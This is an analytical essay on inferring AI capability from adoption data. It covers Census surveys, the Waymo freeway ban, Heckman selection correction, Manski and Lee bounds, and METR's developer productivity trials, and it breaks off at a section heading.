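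Official surveys cover every AI product, but they count firms instead of tasks. The U.S. Census Bureau runs a nationally representative survey of firms every two weeks. Its report *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a more detailed supplement to the survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms are larger than average, so weighting by employment raises the figure to 32%. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions.

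Surveys of workers give a higher number. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. Part of the difference is that employees can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI. None of these figures measures d. A firm with one AI tool for writing advertisements counts as an adopter, even if people still do 99% of its work.

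Survey wording also affects reported AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the new question covers "any of its business functions", which is broader. A rise in reported use across that date may therefore be partly due to the new wording.

Surveys give some support to the adoption-cost explanation. In information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% of very large firms use AI, compared with 18% of all firms. Small firms can buy the same models, so a lack of capability doesn't easily explain the gap, whereas a fixed switching cost would burden small firms most. But the survey question could also produce a gap, because larger firms have more functions in which to use AI. If every business function had an independent 5% chance of using AI, a firm with 20 functions would have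 a 64% chance of using it somewhere, and a firm with three functions only 14%. The sectors also differ, since a bank has more work that a language model can do than a restaurant has.

Firms' plans also suggest that some of those without AI in January 2025 had already decided it was worth having but hadn't started using it. About 9% of firms planned at the time to use AI within six months, and according to the Federal Reserve, actual use was in line with that by the end of June. We can't attribute the whole rise in use to earlier decisions, though, because the models also got better during those six months.

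### Waymo on the freeway

The arithmetic assumes that AI either can or can't do each task, and that each barrier is separate from ability. Waymo's freeway service fits neither assumption. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

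Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

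I think people got freeway driving back both because of a rule and because AI can't do it. The rule covers every freeway trip, including those on which nothing unusual happens. But the regulator imposed it after a failure that Waymo had already tried to fix. Similar incidents had led to a pause in May, and a recall report in June described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. Waymo gradually brought the service back from late July, but its cars kept entering closures.

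The safety record doesn't refute this. It pools all of Waymo's driverless miles, and most of them probably come from city streets, because the company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025. Averages can also hide large differences between places. In the insurance institute's study, the crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Crashes are also the wrong measure for this fault, because Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A fair comparison would require data on how often human drivers enter closed work zones.

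What the ban shows about AI depends on what we count as the task. Suppose that one freeway trip in 200 meets a closure or a police traffic break. The ban returns all 200 trips to people, but that doesn't show that AI can't drive the 199 ordinary ones. Still, nobody knows in advance which trip will be the odd one, so a driverless car has to cope with whatever turns up. The ban supports the claim that in November 2026 Waymo's cars could not do unsupervised freeway driving to California's standard, but not the much bigger claim that AI can't drive on freeways.

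Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order doesn't apply. It may have been protecting its reputation, or it may have doubted that the cars were ready. Either way, no regulator had forced it to give up the revenue from those rides, which makes regulation less plausible as the only explanation.

The case also violates the formula's assumption. Between late July and November, an observer who took deployment as proof of ability would have counted freeway driving among the tasks AI can do. Even on city streets, "handed over" needs some qualification. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" but not autonomous, since remote staff can step in when one has trouble.

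### Could a capable system really go unused?

Many people find the list of adoption costs unconvincing, and they have a point. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel titled one section of an essay "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse). According to Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, almost any job involves many small daily tasks that require judgment and context learned at work, and these tasks vary from day to day. In an earlier post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), Patel denied that big companies hold back because their managers are too stodgy. He had spent many hours trying to get useful work out of language models, and found it hard to make them do anything like normal human labour.

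Competition makes the argument stronger. Firms hire strangers even though new employees need training, supervision and access to confidential files, and can make expensive mistakes, because a good worker is worth it. Firms should accept these problems more readily with an AI system that did the same work for a fraction of the wage, and a firm that refused to use it would lose customers to one that did. Suppose 20 rival firms could use AI for some task, and each has a 50% chance of adopting a capable system within two years. If they decide independently, the chance that none adopts it is about one in a million. So if none has after two years, it's hard to avoid concluding that the system doesn't work well enough.

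The weak point is the assumption that firms decide independently, because competing firms often share the same regulator, insurers and software suppliers. If there is a 20% chance that some shared barrier stops all 20 firms, the chance that none adopts a capable system is about 20%, not one in a million. A lack of adoption would still be decent evidence of a limit, since it would multiply the odds of one by up to five, but adding more firms would hardly strengthen that evidence. Where no rule or contract stands in every firm's way, I think Patel's argument is largely right about work that many firms have had years to automate.

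*Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* argues that new technologies usually take longer to spread than even sophisticated observers expect, and that electricity arguably took up to forty years. The same post predicts that AI will spread faster. Factories had to buy new machines and often rearrange their buildings to use electricity, while an AI system can arrive as a software update. But firms may still have to change who checks the work and who answers for mistakes. People who expect fast adoption and people who expect slow adoption disagree about d in the formula. If firms take up 90% of what AI can do within two years, the fact that humans still do a task after that time multiplies the odds that AI can't do it by ten. If firms take up only 20%, it multiplies those odds by 1.25.

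A system can do most of a worker's tasks and still fall far short of Patel's standard, which is replacing the worker. If a job consists of ten tasks, and AI has a 70% chance of being able to do each one, independently of the others, it can do all ten in only about 3% of jobs. A firm looking for digital employees will find almost none and may buy nothing, even though AI could do 70% of the tasks. So the absence of AI workers in 2025 is good evidence that AI couldn't replace whole workers that year, but much weaker evidence about whether it could do a given task.

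Patel made an exception for coding, which fits both explanations, because coding is among the things language models do best and is also where firms can adopt them at the lowest cost. Seeing cost or reliability change without the other would help separate the two explanations. If use goes up after an insurer starts to cover AI mistakes, with the models unchanged, then cost was holding firms back. If it goes up only when a more reliable model comes out, unreliability is the better explanation, though a more reliable model also needs less checking, which lowers cost. Surveys would also help if they separated firms that tried AI for a task and gave up from firms that never tried, since those that gave up have at least seen how it performs on their own work.

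## Heckman's correction for cases that are never tried

If nobody has given a task to AI, there is no result to examine. Economists studying wages in the 1970s had the same problem with missing data, and James Heckman developed a way to estimate what was missing. His method needs strong assumptions, which are often hard to defend for untried AI tasks.

### Wages of people who don't work

Suppose we want to know what wages women could earn, but we see wages only for women who have jobs. A woman takes a job if it pays more than the lowest wage she would accept, so women with jobs tend to have had better offers. Their average wage then overstates what the others could earn. Selection can also create false patterns. If mothers accept only well-paid jobs because childcare is expensive, working mothers may earn more than other working women even though employers offer both groups the same wages.

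Heckman's *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979) treats selection bias as omitted-variable bias. A wage regression on working women leaves out whatever led them to work, and so to appear in the data. If we can estimate that missing factor and add it to the regression, we can recover the wages that all women could earn.

AI results have the same gap, because we only know how well AI does on tasks where someone has tried it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) relates workers' traits to the time AI saves them, using a regression that includes only people who use AI. Motivation strongly predicts who uses it, so colleagues who don't might not save as much time if they did.

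### The two equations

Heckman's model has one equation for whether a case enters the data and another for its outcome. For AI tasks, they are:

someone tries AI on the task if zγ + u > 0

AI's score = xβ + e, which we see only if someone tried it

- z is what we know about a task that affects whether anyone tries AI on it, such as how easily the office can get a licence. γ is the weight of each such factor.
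- u is everything else that affects whether someone tries it, such as a worker's hunch that AI would do well. It follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- x is what we know about a task that affects AI's score, such as the length of the documents, and β is the weight of each factor.
- e is everything else that affects the score. It follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
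- ρ is the correlation between u and e. If workers' hunches are any good, ρ is positive.

Across all tasks u averages 0, but people try AI only where u is high enough. Among tried tasks, the average of u is

λ(zγ) = φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at zγ, and Φ is the area to the left of that point, which is also the probability that someone tries the task. Economists call λ the *inverse Mills ratio*. It is close to 0 when people try nearly everything and grows as they try less. Each extra unit of u comes with ρσ extra points of score on average, so

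average score on tried tasks = xβ + ρσλ(zγ)

average score on untried tasks = xβ − ρσλ(−zγ)

Suppose people try AI on half of all tasks, σ is 20 points and ρ is 0.5. A 50% chance of being tried means zγ = 0, so λ = 0.399/0.5 = 0.798. Tried tasks therefore score 0.5 × 20 × 0.798, or about 8 points, above the overall average, and untried tasks would score about 8 points below it. If the overall average is 60, the average we observe is 68, and the untried tasks would average 52.

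The gap stays near 16 to 20 points whatever share people try, but how it splits changes a lot:

| Share of tasks tried | Tried tasks, points above the overall average | Untried tasks, points below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 17.5 |

AI's record on the tasks people have tried it on is a poor guide to the rest when they have tried only a tenth of them. Once they have tried nine tenths, the record is close to AI's success rate across all tasks, but the tasks left over are much harder than average.

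Some evidence suggests that ρ is positive. Anthropic found that in its chat app, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 19 hours, compared with 2 hours on a fixed set of tasks from the evaluation group METR. One reason it gives is that users bring tasks "they're more confident will work". Users can also split a long task into steps and correct the model as it goes, so selection explains only part of the difference. For some kinds of work ρ could be negative. For example, if a programmer fixes easy bugs by hand and turns to AI only when stuck, AI will look worse than it is.

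### Two steps, and two offices

Estimating the model takes two steps. The first step fits a *probit*, a regression that uses the bell curve to predict a yes-or-no outcome, to all the tasks, tried and untried. This estimates γ, which gives a value of λ for each task. The second step regresses the scores of only the tried tasks on x and λ together, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. The predicted score on a typical task, whether or not anyone tried it, is xβ without the λ term.

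The probit needs a list of the untried tasks, but an AI company's usage logs contain only the tried ones. A law firm's list of matters or a software team's list of open bugs would work, because people add each item before deciding how to handle it.

To see where the correction gets its information, suppose two offices do the same kind of work with the same AI system. In one, everybody has a licence and people try AI on 80% of tasks. In the other, staff share a few licences and try AI on 20%.

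| | Share tried | λ | Average score on tried tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of licences | 80% | 0.35 | 63.5 |
| Few licences | 20% | 1.40 | 74.0 |

The second office has higher scores because its staff save their scarce licences for the tasks that look most promising, so a manager who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that AI suits that office better. Its λ is 1.05 higher than the first office's and its average score is 10.5 points higher, so each unit of λ adds 10 points. If staff tried AI on every task, λ would be 0 and the average score in both offices would be 63.5 − 10 × 0.35 = 60.

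The calculation assumes that the number of licences affects whether people try AI but not how well it does once they try it. This is the *exclusion restriction*, which requires some factor to appear in z but not in x. If there were no selection and the second office simply had easier work, the scores of 63.5 and 74 would be correct for all of each office's tasks, and the correction would wrongly lower both to 60. We cannot tell from the table which explanation is true.

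### Looking for a factor to exclude

Variables that predict who tries AI are easy to find. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that European workers use generative AI more in occupations that are more exposed to it, even after controlling for skills and industry. But exposure measures how well AI suits the work, so it should also affect the scores, and Heckman's correction needs a variable that predicts who tries AI without affecting the scores.

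Staggered access looks more promising. If a firm gives AI to one office in January and another in June, people in the first office will try more tasks in the months between. This approach fails if the firm starts with the teams where it expects the best results, or if we compare January's scores with June's and the model has improved in the meantime. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) takes a related approach, using the launch of an AI feature on the financial data platform FactSet. The difficulty is that analysts choose their own platform, and before the launch FactSet's users were already younger and more often from elite universities. Most of the growth afterwards came from existing users or analysts like them, which, according to the study, eases the concern about self-selection but doesn't remove it.

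A price rise also makes people try fewer tasks, but it may change how they use AI. Anthropic (2026) found that users already match models to tasks, choosing its most capable class, Opus, more often for coding and less often for tutoring. If Opus became more expensive, some would switch to a weaker model, and scores would fall even if they tried the same tasks. A price change is a good candidate only if people keep using the same model in the same way.

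Privacy rules can block AI for reasons that have nothing to do with difficulty. A bank might restrict its use on files from clients in one country. The restriction fails as an excluded factor if those files are in another language, or if staff remove so many details that the AI no longer has what it needs. A total ban doesn't help either, because it leaves no scores from the restricted files. The two-office calculation would then have only one point, and we could not draw a line. A rule that requires a manager's approval would be more informative than a ban, as long as managers don't approve only the easy cases.

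Randomly assigned licences are the best of these candidates, since people with and without one will have similar work on average. They have the same problem as bans, though, if people without a licence can't use AI at all. Randomly varying how easily people can use it would be better, for instance by giving some people 20 requests a week and others 200. Even this can fail if heavier users get better at prompting. Anthropic finds that its longer-standing users have more success, so comparing people in their first few weeks would help.

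People with access to an AI tool also don't always use it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied a platform where workers bid for jobs and their membership plan determined whether they had access to an AI tool for writing bids. Those with access used it for only 18.8% of their bids. Randomizing access to such a tool would leave most bids untried, and we would still need the model to draw any conclusions about them.

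No one can prove that an exclusion restriction holds, but some checks can expose a bad one. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) used AI policy combined with an industry's readiness for AI as a source of variation in firms' AI capability. If that combination affects productivity only through AI, it shouldn't predict productivity in firms that have no AI. The estimated effect was 0.038 among firms with AI and close to zero among those without. For the two offices, the matching check would compare how well people did their tasks before AI arrived. A large difference would suggest that one office has easier work.

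Researchers can avoid the problem if they can randomly assign the tasks on which people use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), some participants chose whether to use a chatbot on simple tasks, while others were randomly assigned to use it or not. The random group shows how AI affects time and effort even on tasks where people would not have chosen it. Unlike Heckman's correction, this method doesn't require assuming bell curves or finding an excluded factor.

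### How much depends on the bell curve

Heckman's formula for λ comes from the assumption that u and e follow bell curves. How much this assumption matters depends on the data. If u is instead spread evenly over a range, the average score on tried tasks is the overall average μ plus some constant k times the share of tasks that people didn't try. For the two offices this gives 63.5 = μ + 0.2k and 74 = μ + 0.8k, so μ = 60, the same as before.

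But if the offices had tried only 20% and 10% of their tasks, with scores of 74 and 77.5, assuming a bell curve would still give an estimate of 60, while assuming an even spread would give 46. The estimate now depends heavily on the assumed shape because both offices have left most of their tasks untried. The correction is therefore least reliable when hardly anyone has tried AI, which is when we would most like to use it.

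Toomet and Henningsen, in *Sample Selection Models in R*, tested the method on simulated data where they knew the right answers. When the errors were skewed instead of bell-shaped, one estimate that should have been 0 came out at −0.71, with a standard error of 0.04. The software warned that this run had failed to converge. A second run, with skewed errors and no excluded factor, gave no such warning, yet the same estimate came out at −0.55, with a standard error of 0.02. *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, by Yamagata and Orme (2005), reports simulations in which a common way of fitting the model could falsely indicate severe selection bias when the errors didn't follow a bell curve.

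Without an excluded factor, the model can still produce an answer, but only because λ is a curve and the effect of x on the score is a straight line. Over the middle of its range λ is nearly straight too, so the regression can hardly separate the two. When Toomet and Henningsen removed the excluded factor from a simulation of 500 cases, the standard error of the baseline outcome rose from 0.13 to 0.56. Their estimate of ρ was −0.13, give or take 0.73, when the true value was −0.7. The method worked well again when they made the chance of being observed vary from almost 0 to almost 1, since selection hardly matters for cases that are nearly always observed.

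Researchers have often used the correction anyway. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that had used it and found potentially valid exclusion restrictions in only four. Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair?*, concluded from a survey of simulation studies that when λ and x are highly correlated, a plain regression on the selected cases is the most robust of the simple methods.

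That is a fair reason to distrust a corrected number, but reporting the average score on tried tasks as the average for all tasks also requires an assumption, that ρ is 0. If half the tasks have scores, those scores average 68, and σ is 20, then the overall average is 68 when ρ is 0, 64 when it is 0.25, 60 when it is 0.5 and 56 when it is 0.75. Without a good excluded factor, I would rather see that range than any one of the four numbers.

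### When the result is pass or fail

Heckman's two-step correction doesn't suit the many AI tests that record only whether the system passed. The second step is a linear regression, which can predict a pass rate above 100%, and the correction assumes bell-shaped errors, which a pass-or-fail result can't have. Bushway and colleagues list using it on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a court convicted someone, among the common mistakes in criminology.

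The usual replacement is a *bivariate probit*, which uses a probit for both equations and fits them together. AI passes if xβ + e > 0, we see the result only if zγ + u > 0, and u and e again have correlation ρ. Suppose that people try half of the tasks, that AI would pass half of all tasks, and that ρ is 0.5. The chance that a task is both tried and passed is then

1/4 + arcsin(0.5)/(2π) = 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3

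People give AI half the tasks, and it passes two thirds of them. It would pass only one third of the other half. Anyone who saw only the results for the tasks it was given would estimate its overall pass rate at 67% instead of 50%.

This version fixes the problem with pass-or-fail results, but it still needs a factor that affects selection and not the result. Bushway and colleagues describe a study of police traffic stops that used this version correctly but never reached a stable answer, because there was no such factor.

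### Weighting by the chance of being tried

A simpler method is *inverse probability weighting*, which gives each tried task a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being tried. If people tried 40 of 50 routine tasks, with an average score of 80, and 10 of 50 unusual tasks, with an average score of 40, the plain average over the 50 tried tasks is 72. Weighting counts each tried routine task as 50/40 = 1.25 tasks and each tried unusual task as 50/10 = 5, so the weighted average is (50 × 80 + 50 × 40)/100 = 60.

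Weighting doesn't require a bell curve, but it assumes that the tried tasks in each group are typical of the group. If people picked the ten unusual tasks that looked easiest, the true average for unusual tasks is below 40, and weighting multiplies the influence of those ten by five. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested both methods on simulated data where the hidden factors behind selection and outcome had a correlation of 0.9. In the regions with the least data, prediction ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 64% with no correction and only 43% with weights based on the true selection probabilities. Heckman's method reached 89% with an excluded factor, but its two-step version reached only 40% without one.

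Weighting can't account for tasks that nobody ever tries, because their probability of being tried is 0 and there is no tried task to give a weight to. If the example included 25 more tasks on which the firm bars AI, the weighted average would stay at 60 however well AI would do on them. The true average over all 125 tasks would be 48 if AI would score 0 on the barred tasks, and 68 if it would score 100.

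Heckman's model gives an estimate for the barred tasks, since we can put their x into xβ. But this assumes that the same β holds for them, and no observed result can confirm that. The assumption may be reasonable if the tasks are barred only because of a client's address, but it is much less reasonable if AI has never done that kind of work anywhere.

### Attempts to correct AI results

Few studies have applied these methods to AI's performance, and none seems to have estimated how well AI would do on work that people have never given it. Some recent papers come close. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) fits Heckman's model to Chinese firms with visible AI activity, but its outcome is their borrowing costs. It found no significant correction term and concluded that selection was not a serious problem. That conclusion follows only if its excluded factor,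 the share of executives with a technology background, does not directly affect borrowing costs.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) is closer to the subject. Few users rate a chatbot's answers, and those who do may not be typical, so the paper models which conversations get a rating and adjusts the estimated quality. It does this by grouping similar conversations, which is more like weighting than Heckman's correction. It therefore has the same weakness as weighting, since rated and unrated conversations in the same group may differ.

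Heckman's correction can also be applied to missing benchmark scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public scores for language models and reports that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented. Howe applied Heckman's model to similar gaps in an archive of results from machine-learning papers. A paper usually reports results on only some of the standard datasets, and its authors may leave out those where their method did badly. With no excluded factor, 8 of the 13 fits ended with ρ at exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the data couldn't determine it. The other five estimates differed even in sign. They included 0.87 for one pair of image-recognition datasets, consistent with authors reporting their better results, and −0.90 for machine translation.

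Howe presents these results as a warning and suggests that conferences' page limits and datasets' release dates might repair the method. Page limits would work if shorter papers left out datasets at random, but authors short of space probably cut their worst results first, which is the selection the model is meant to capture. The bigger risk is that conferences with strict limits attract better methods, in which case the limit would predict the scores directly. Release dates have a similar weakness, because a paper written soon after a dataset appears may use older methods than one written three years later.

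## Bounds on missing tasks: the METR developer trial

Heckman's correction fills in missing results by assuming how they are distributed. The economist Charles Manski asked what we can conclude if we assume nothing about them. The answer is a range instead of a single number. The ends of the range are its *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and any assumptions we make.

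### Worst-case bounds

Suppose people try AI on 60% of tasks and it succeeds on 80% of those, which is 0.6 × 80% = 48% of all tasks. Its success rate over all tasks could then be anywhere from 48%, if it would fail on every untried task, to 48% + 40% = 88%, if it would succeed on all of them.

The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the results are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that the width equals the missing share and traces the method to a 1989 paper by Manski. More data of the same kind won't narrow the range. The bounds are 48% and 88% whether people tried 600 tasks out of 1,000 or 600,000 out of a million. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that missing results are a different problem from too small a sample.

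To narrow the range, we have to assume something about the untried tasks:

| On untried tasks, AI would do | Success rate over all tasks |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 48% to 88% |
| No better than on tried tasks | 48% to 80% |
| No worse than on tried tasks | 80% to 88% |
| Exactly as well as on tried tasks | 80% |

The second row is correct if people try AI on the tasks it does best, and the third is correct if they turn to it only when they are stuck. Anyone who quotes the 80% as AI's overall success rate is assuming that the last row is correct.

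Comparing AI with people is harder because results are missing on both sides. If people do the other 40% of the tasks and succeed on 90% of those, their success rate over all tasks is between 36% and 96%. AI could be anywhere from 48 points worse than people to 52 points better. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such ranges often include zero, and that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in the 1950s but gave them up because they were too wide.

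Reporting only the bounds can also lose information. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two datasets may give the same bounds even though only one of them clearly shows an effect in some group. So it makes sense to report the 80% on tried tasks alongside the range for all tasks.

Worst-case bounds also require an outcome with a minimum and a maximum. A success rate has both, but a task can take any amount of time, so average completion time would have no upper bound. This limits their use for the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers, which measured time.

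### When people drop out of one group

A randomized trial avoids much of the selection bias because it randomly assigns which tasks people do with AI. But the comparison becomes biased if people then abandon more tasks in one group than in the other. In 2009 the economist David Lee published a way to bound this bias, which he used to study how a job training programme affected wages.

Suppose a trial assigns 100 tasks to be done with AI and 100 similar tasks to be done without it. Developers finish 90 of the first group and 72 of the second. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) states the two assumptions that Lee's method needs. The first is random assignment. The second is that the treatment affects completion in the same direction for everyone, which here means that having AI never makes a developer abandon a task they would have finished without it.

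If so, developers would finish 72 of every 100 tasks either way, and another 18 only if they had AI. The no-AI average includes only the first kind, so to compare the same kind of task, we should also remove those 18 from the 90 finished with AI, or a fifth of them. We don't know which ones they are, so we try both extremes. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) sets out this procedure step by step.

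Say the 90 tasks fall into five equal groups that took 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 hours, for an average of 2 hours, while the 72 tasks without AI took 2.5 hours on average:

| Tasks removed from the AI group | Average time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 20% |
| The fastest fifth | 2.375 hours | 5% |
| The slowest fifth | 1.25 hours | 50% |

AI therefore saves between 5% and 50% of the time on tasks that developers would finish either way. The untrimmed estimate of 20% lies inside this range, and *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) proves that the untrimmed estimate always will. So Lee's method can show how far off that estimate might be, but never that it is wrong.

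*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used these bounds in a field experiment on ways of working with AI, in which a smaller share of the treated group produced a document. On one task, the estimated effect was −4.96 and the bounds were −7.01 and −3.34, so the treatment did harm even in the best case. On another, the estimate was +0.77 but the bounds were −1.58 and +1.90, so the treatment could have helped or harmed. The bounds assume that the treatment pushes everyone the same way, which was also less clear on this second task.

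Lee's bounds deal with tasks that enter a trial and then go missing from one arm. If people keep a task out of the trial altogether, it is missing from both arms, and trimming can't correct for that. METR had both problems, and the second was much worse.

### The first trial: 19% slower

METR, which also measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, ran its first trial of developers from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers who maintain large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on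 each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could also choose not to use AI.

They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The forecast accounts for how hard each task looked before the coin flip. This mattered because the AI-allowed tasks happened to look somewhat harder, and a plain comparison of average times would have shown a 34% slowdown. With logarithms, a task that goes from one hour to two counts as much as one that goes from ten to twenty. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, and by this measure developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

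The developers had expected to take 24% less time with AI, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Selection doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Developers failed to finish 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it, so Lee's method would trim only about 2% of the AI group. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown was 21%. Developers also chose to drop 24 other tasks, mostly because the tasks proved too hard or no longer mattered, and the researchers found no sign that random assignment influenced those choices.

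Becker and colleagues worried that developers who relied heavily on AI might have declined to take part because they didn't want to lose it for half their tasks. Nobody mentioned this during recruitment, but one participant said after the study that they were unlikely to join another for that reason.

The researchers thought the most likely causes were the developers' overconfidence in AI, the size of the projects, how well the developers already knew them, unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked, and unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Most of these causes would matter less on a small new project, and the researchers warn against applying their result to programmers in general.

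### What broke the follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but called them an unreliable signal.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
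|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so sampling error alone could account for the apparent savings. The bigger difficulty is what was missing.

More developers declined to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. If those who refused are the ones AI helps most, the estimated saving is too small. This bias could also affect the results for the returning developers, since six of the original 16 are absent from the second trial and those who came back may be the ones who least mind working without AI.

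Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. These omissions also make the time saving look too small, and probably by more, because developers left out the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time.

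Some tasks were dropped after the coin flip, because developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. This probably again hides some of the time AI saves. If developers give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining no-AI tasks will take less time on average than the full set would have. The regression controls for forecast time, which corrects part of this bias, but not the part due to tasks that were unexpectedly slow. Lee's bounds would suit this problem, which METR thought less severe than the first two.

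METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer might accept a tedious day of manual work at $150 an hour but not at $50, so the cut probably led to more refusals and withheld tasks, adding to the bias they cause in the estimate. We therefore can't use the rise in refusals to measure how much AI had improved, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

It is unclear which way other faults bias the estimate. Developers who ran an AI agent often did something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting all of the waiting time would understate the time saved, and counting none of it would overstate the savings. Some developers also reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

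METR called its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers because the main selection effects all bias it in the same direction. This bound is weaker than Manski's or Lee's, which follow from the data and a stated assumption, because it rests on METR's judgment about the direction of a bias. It also applies only to the estimate, not to the whole interval, so a small slowdown on the submitted tasks remains possible.

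The judgment depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since participants in the first trial believed AI had sped them up on average when it had slowed them down. But developers only need to rank tasks roughly correctly to choose which ones to withhold, and there is some evidence that they can.

### How much could the missing tasks matter?

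That evidence comes from an outside reanalysis of the follow-up's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). It estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample. On tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the speedup was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. The developers therefore seem to have been broadly right about which tasks AI would speed up more, but to have greatly overestimated the difference. The reanalysis gives no margins of error, so even this conclusion is tentative.

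It then made a rough allowance for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones had effects near the top of the observed range. For developers, it started from the 25% speedup of the one who gained most. Averaging the observed and assumed effects gave a speedup of about 20%. The author deliberately chose values that leaned towards large selection effects, and warned that no method could truly correct for unobserved tasks.

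A different assumption gives a much bigger number. The following is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that developers withheld a fifth of all their tasks, and that AI would have cut the time on those by 90%, as in the example of 20 hours falling to 2. Suppose also that the returning developers' 18% saving is right for the other four fifths. On the log scale that METR uses, the average is

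0.8 × ln(0.82) + 0.2 × ln(0.10) = −0.62

and e^−0.62 is 0.54, so AI would reduce the time by about 46% instead of 18%. Other assumptions about the withheld fifth give other answers:

| Time AI saves on the withheld fifth | Average saving if it is 18% on submitted tasks | Average saving if it is 4% on submitted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 10% |
| 50% | 26% | 16% |
| 90% | 46% | 39% |

In the bottom row, most of the saving comes from tasks that were never in the trial. The data don't rule that row out, but it is an extreme case. The survey counted developers who withheld *some* tasks, and 40% of the developers would each have to withhold half of theirs for the missing tasks to reach a fifth of the total. METR thought that selection affected only a minority of tasks, which limits the bias.

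The reanalysis stays near 20% because it assumes that the missing tasks resemble the most favourable ones in the sample. That is reasonable if developers withheld tasks somewhat at random, but not if they withheld every task on which AI is ten times as fast, because the sample would then contain nothing like them. So the 20% is not an upper bound, but the reanalysis does show that reaching 46% would require a large number of missing tasks that are very different from those developers submitted.

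### Speedup on which tasks?

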